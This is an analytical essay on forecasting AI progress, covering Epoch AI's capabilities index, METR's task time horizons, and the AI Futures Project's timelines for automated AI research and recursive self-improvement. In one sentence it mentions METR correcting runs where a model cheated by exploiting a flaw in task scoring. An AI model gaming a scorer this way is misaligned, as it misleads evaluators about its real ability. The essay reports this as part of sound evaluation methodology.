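Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The scale also depends on which benchmarks go into it, and mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented. The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are especially uncertain and probably too high, because few models have done well on them.

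### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI, which wrote the paper with researchers and funding from Google DeepMind, uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks for the index. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score with a 90% range.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model. The highest score in the data was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June.

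A forecaster can convert such a trend back into test scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

Forecasters who use the common scale still have to choose which curve to fit. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models worked best on three of four measures, including the index. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

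### When the test itself changes

Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, questions whether long trends measure the same thing throughout. When a test is saturated, researchers often replace it with a harder version, and a forecaster who wants a longer record has to join the two. Costa compared systems that had taken both versions:

new score = constant + β × old score

If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount and the trend keeps its slope, but a β of 1.2 makes the trend a fifth steeper at the join, even if progress has not changed. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro, Costa's β was 0.98 with scores expressed as log odds, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with the logarithm of the percentages. METR's change of task suite gave a β of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale.

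Costa concludes that a forecast of a date is a claim about a particular version of a measure, including how its parts were joined. The principle is sound, but the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the estimate of 0.98 runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and detecting a 10% change in slope would require about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and demands more reasoning, so some of the change may reflect a real difference in what it measures.

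The common scale partly addresses this objection because it gives each test its own difficulty and slope, so a successor can be steeper than the original without bending the overall trend. Costa cites the work of Ho and colleagues among foundations that are better than joining two sets of scores.

The scale also seems fairly stable. The 2025 paper lists the capabilities of 17 models, which can be compared with the September 2026 index once they are converted to its scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. None of the other 15 models moved by more than 2.3 points, or about two months of progress at the recent rate. But the two versions share much of their data, and the comparison includes no model better than GPT-5, although forecasts depend on the scale being stable above that level.

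Other parts of the objection remain. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together when it adds data, so an old model's score can change, and it may also revisit the two fixed points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put progress at 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, instead of 6 and 14. It used data from further back and divided the record by date instead of by type of model. Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its weight without any change in the models.

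Anyone forecasting that the index will reach 170 by January 2027 therefore needs to specify which version of the index counts. They could fix the list of benchmarks and the two reference models in advance, or convert the forecast into a score on a named version of one test. The second option is easier to check, but it brings back the uncertainty about that test's slope and ceiling.

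## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many tests on one scale, but its units mean little outside the index. METR's time horizons use a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work.

Much of the case for fast AI progress now relies on METR's chart of horizons against release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A forecast based on the chart can be wrong if horizons stop growing at the expected rate, or if the trend continues but success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to success at real work.

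### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR has a suite of automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the human time. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

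METR then gives an AI model the tools it needs and runs it six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^s)

The parameter s sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. LEAP's experts had to forecast the 80% horizon, where that chance is 80%. METR first found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, as tdo noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two figures imply that s is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

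The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

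Task length works as a measure of difficulty because it predicts well whether an AI will succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because AI agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step.

### How fast horizons double

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a larger suite and found a faster rate for recent models. The latest estimate, from November 2026, is 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, then:

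horizon after t months = H × 2^(t/d)

The table applies this to a horizon of five hours, roughly the record at the end of 2025.

| Published | Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 35 hours |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 87 hours |
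| November 2026 | New suite with longer tasks | 3.6 months | 50 hours |

Even rounding matters here. METR's "seven months" is 196 days in its later table, or 6.4 months, which gives 18 hours instead of 16.

The November figure of 3.6 months is not good evidence that progress has sped up since January, because it lies just inside METR's confidence interval for models since 2023, which was 107 to 161 days (3.5 to 5.3 months). The January update also left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, so most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the choice of starting year.

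The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing others, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. A forecaster starting from a horizon of five hours would have predicted 23 hours a year later with the old suite and 35 with the new one. METR thinks the added tasks were probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty.

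The shape of the curve seems a safer assumption. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. It has not adopted an S-shaped curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small differences in early data would give very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

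On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, forecast what the record 50% horizon would be at the end of the year, which provides a test of the method. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the recent, faster rate continued, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

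Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, which would imply a doubling every two months. Because the measurement was so noisy, Cotra relied more on the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks in the data that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

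Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. To grow from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, the horizon would have to double every 3.3 months. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, it would reach only 60 hours.

### Running out of long tasks

METR had tried to prepare for stronger models by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January update. This brought the upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval down from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Then Opus 4.6 solved most of the long tasks too, and its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, which amounts to about 16 months of progress if task length doubles every 4.3 months.

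METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, so each suite of tasks can only measure time horizons up to a certain length. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data. One badly written task can then move the estimate by hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated. When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

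METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

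### Judging the forecasts

If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the March forecast that replaced it. Horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to count the errors in doublings. The January forecast was closer. Its median was 0.7 doublings too low, while a horizon of 100 hours would be 1.3 doublings above the reported one.

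Only a few weeks of the year remain, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would take nearly five months to get from 40 hours to 100. METR doesn't test every model and usually needs at least a week or two to test one, so a newer system may already exceed the published record. Cotra was also guessing at the true horizon, and doubted that METR would build tasks long enough to measure it. Because the measured figure is based on a few very long tasks, it suggests that Cotra's guess was too high but can't show that it was wrong.

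A plain extrapolation did better than either forecast. A task length of five hours that doubles every 4.3 months reaches 35 hours after a year. METR published that doubling time two weeks after Cotra's first forecast, so Cotra could not have used the published figure then. It was available by March, but Cotra gave more weight to a single striking model.

Results since the first paper support exponential growth, but at a faster rate than the headline figure of one doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. At the headline rate, the longest horizon would have reached eight hours by November 2026. The reported figure was 40 hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. This comparison combines results from different task suites, which Costa warned against, but a change of tasks is unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

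People who expected a sudden leap overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. By METR's central estimates, the record passed eight hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6. When horizons double this quickly, a forecast that is four times too high can come true only half a year late.

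### Are the human times right?

All of these numbers depend on how long the tasks take people, and for the longest tasks METR mostly has estimates rather than measured times. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. According to Faisal, most of the times in the November suite are estimates too.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

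One would expect this if the errors affect all tasks alike, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the trend line upwards without changing its slope. At 4.3 months per doubling, such an error would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, a typical professional would take longer on the long tasks than METR's times suggest, so recent models' horizons would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter. Estimated times could equally cause the opposite error. If experts overestimate how long untimed tasks take, the newest horizons are too high and part of the growth since 2025 is an artefact.

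In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

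Some of the rapid growth after 2023 probably came from crossing that easy stretch, which GPT-4 entered with a horizon of about three and a half minutes. But growth did not slow after models had crossed it. On METR's January suite, the record rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months on the harder part of the scale.

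Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI ability itself is growing exponentially. Hours of human work are at least a real quantity, so it still makes sense to forecast that AI will do 100-hour tasks of a certain kind by a certain date. But if Lewis is right, the slope of METR's chart can't be read as the speed at which AI is becoming more intelligent.

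### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The sharpest criticism of the chart concerns its relevance to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own employees give to AI. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that METR-style estimates for matching models are 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours).

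Naam derived those longer figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into horizons; METR did not measure them. The conversion extends METR's scale into the range where METR's own measurements were least reliable. Naam's higher ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, compare the companies' figures with a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of September. The ratios for matching models are a fairer comparison. But the gap exists even without the conversion, since METR's measured 80% horizon for the Mythos preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, 12 times the OpenAI figure and 21 times Google's.

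OpenAI's own reports are more encouraging than the 16-minute figure. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second report on where its agents' performance remains uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the November report says that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

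A success rate of 46% on tasks of that length puts OpenAI's internal 50% horizon at about two hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is a working week, about 20 times as long. The gap is large at both the 50% and 80% success rates, but the 80% figure makes it look larger and makes AI look able to do only very short jobs.

One reason may be that employees sometimes ask for things no agent could deliver, because the request is unclear or the idea doesn't work. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this, whatever their length. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, these impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under five, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. The 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to impossible tasks, though this calculation doesn't show how many of the companies' tasks are impossible. Naam's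 post includes a reply to this objection.

The two measures also assume different workers. METR says that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do its two-hour tasks in two hours. A company's estimates presumably refer to employees who already know the code and may need 15 minutes for something that would take a newcomer an afternoon. If so, part of the gap arises because the same task counts as more hours in METR's measure.

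The rest probably reflects how tidy METR's tasks are. They are self-contained and have a clear measure of success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. AI models from early 2025, when the record horizon was about an hour, slowed down the experienced open-source developers in METR's trials. METR believes that later models save time, but the trials have become unreliable because many developers now refuse to work without AI on the tasks where it helps most.

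OpenAI's figures also vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Fortune (2026) reports, using OpenAI's September data, that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The resolution rule determines whether such tasks count as successes for AI, and this choice can greatly change the time horizon.

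The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If real-world horizons are always a twentieth of METR's, and METR's double every 3.6 months, real-world horizons follow the same trend about 16 months later, and a forecaster could simply add that delay. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

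Four months is a short record, and the tasks changed during that time. OpenAI's September report notes that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. People hand over harder tasks as they learn what agents can do, which can hold the success rate down even while the agents improve. METR's suites change too, but METR can run old and new models on the same tasks, which isn't possible with a company's daily workload. A better test would give successive models the same sample of real requests.

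Another possible reply, which Naam also discusses, is that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Work that needs judgement

The November update included some tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its researchers assess the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, but models had improved at the task. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

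A plausible reason for the difference is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI gives the same explanation for finding faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up. METR's long trend comes from tasks that a computer can check, so it covers the work in which AI was likely to improve fastest.

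METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the November rate, and the delay would be longer if progress in that field were slower. There is hardly a trend to extend yet for tasks that require judgement, because the tasks are few and the grades are coarse. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

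### Do month-long tasks exist?

Cotra argues that horizons could become less useful for forecasting as they grow impressively long, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long software project usually consists of shorter pieces that different people can do at the same time, and a project of several years nearly always does. METR already excludes the obvious cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task.

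If most long projects can be divided up this way, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Going from 80-hour tasks to 8,000-hour ones would then take much less time than 6.6 more doublings. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because a team does better when its members understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient enough to keep far more detailed plans and records than people do, so dividing up the work may succeed for a surprisingly large class of software.

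A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring such projects instead by the calendar time a large team of people would need. By this measure, a project that is easy to divide among people counts as short no matter how many total hours of work it takes, while a proof that takes one mathematician a year of thought still counts as long.

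## Forecasts of automated AI research

No benchmark measures whether AI could replace a company's programmers or researchers. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, has to forecast this by combining several trends and guessing how they are linked. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027.

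The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario.

### The curve behind AI 2027

The milestone the team tried to date was a "superhuman coder". Roughly, this meant AI as productive as a company whose programmers all matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. One of their two methods started from METR's horizon at an 80% success rate, which they put at 15 minutes, and assumed that it would double in 4.5 months. In some simulations every later doubling took just as long. In others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings took:

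4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This total can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value, as the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The table gives the months needed to reach different horizons, counting 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out any help from AI with the research.

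| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought six weeks would be enough. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, that 80-fold disagreement moves the forecast date by only eight months. Starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays it by only another eight months. titotal objected that countless curves grow faster than an exponential, and that the team had not tested this one against data or allowed for any uncertainty in the 10% figure.

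Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. But he defended the curve's general shape, arguing that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, and that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day ones. He considered the model the least bad available and still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

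His argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend comes before 2027, as the early dates required. Later results don't settle this either. After twelve months, a constant doubling time gives a horizon of 95 minutes and a shrinking one gives 115. The record in April 2026 was 90 minutes, which favours the constant doubling time, but in May it jumped to 186, above both curves. A simplified graph the team had circulated showed a horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, which was clearly too fast.

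### From horizons to research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) describes the group's new model. Its first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. The forecaster extends METR's trend and guesses what horizon an automated coder would need. The model then slows the trend if computing power and staff grow more slowly, and speeds it up if AI accelerates research or if each doubling of the horizon gets easier.

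The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers redundant. Reaching that point takes more than fast programming, because a company has limited computing power for experiments. The model therefore tracks "research taste" as well, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces more progress from the same computing power, and that progress gives the next AI system better taste.

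In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. Its progress speeds up only if taste improves fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With the median inputs and no extra computing, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, successive doublings get faster.

The group says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Nobody has measured what time horizon an automated coder needs, and Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Going from one to the other requires about ten doublings, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. Replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. The group had no direct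 trend for research taste, so they estimated its growth from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

### The revisions up to August 2026

| Published | Median forecasts | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland mid-2032 | AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding |
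| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Horizons were growing faster |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New ways to estimate the same date |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo's first date is for runaway self-improvement, Lifland's first is for the superhuman coder, and the later dates are for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone.

The December model put the arrival of the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old model had. The group attributed about two of the five years to a lower estimate of AI's contribution before full automation. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, which ignores falling research productivity. An error in its code also exaggerated AI's early contribution. Revised estimates of horizon growth, slower growth in computing and staff, and the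 limited supply of computing for experiments each added about a year. The group acknowledged that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

New evidence mattered more in April. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's new task suite and results for new models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons grow exponentially with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by six months. Claude Opus 4.6 had also led Cotra to forecast 100-hour horizons, which now looks too high.

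In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the group's original scenario and found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this figure to 75%. The figure depends on the weighting, and the first version had already given 75% when averaging over individual predictions instead of categories.

By August they doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

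months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Starting instead from 4, the average uplift Anthropic's employees had reported, gives 13 months. Starting from 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound based on a METR study of programmers, gives 44 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting value, and employees' own estimates are a poor way to find it. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had concluded that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them.

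Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, horizons and company revenue all led to nearly the same date "independently". But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be. The August update specified that the dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had previously assumed this and others had not given it much thought, so the earlier dates may not all be forecasts of the same thing.

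### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Its staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, but it does accept access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

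METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

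Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. In the second case, part of the acceleration is an artefact.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

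Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

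### A result the model had nearly ruled out

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures lead to about the same number, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is 0.72, for a factor of 1.72. The group also estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

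Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

However, the 1.7 is an estimate, not a result like a benchmark score. If METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, replaces the 1.9, the same calculation gives 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. METR's public evidence is probably too weak to raise a probability from 4% to 50%, given that METR would accept an overall figure near 1.3.

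To revise their dates, the group kept the model and its ranges of inputs but discarded every simulated run that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November. In half of the remaining runs, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. That date moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because in most of the remaining runs the speed-up had been lower than that in May and had grown faster to reach 1.7.

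Discarding runs that contradict the data is a standard way to update a model, but here fewer than one run in 25 can have survived, and those had unusual combinations of inputs. If the model's structure is at fault, a run could match November for the wrong reason and still mislead about 2027. The group looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion.

They also tried simpler methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
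|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |

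All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The simple methods are not fully independent, since most use data from Anthropic and the same people chose how to extend each trend. Several leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. The method based on staff reports could give a date that is too early if employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

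### How much labour does a doubling take?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated what METR's estimate implies for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI improves through larger training runs and through better software. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

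rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of research takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra estimated that it would take four to nine times the labour, then raised the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

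That match is some support for METR's estimate, but anyone who doubts that AI lets researchers do ten days' work in one also has a reason to doubt that AI has nearly doubled the rate of progress. OpenAI's records give some grounds for doubting the tenfold speedup, since its agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though Anthropic's agents may be better.

The formula also shows how a shortage of computing could slow progress, since each further doubling of software progress takes four times as much labour. Some economists expect a tighter limit, where extra labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this view, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing. That argument depends on METR being right about what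 caused that increase.

Davidson still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, which he always found more plausible than an early bottleneck. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, and better researchers can't make those affordable sooner. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will then keep accelerating.

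### Responsive forecasters or a loose model?

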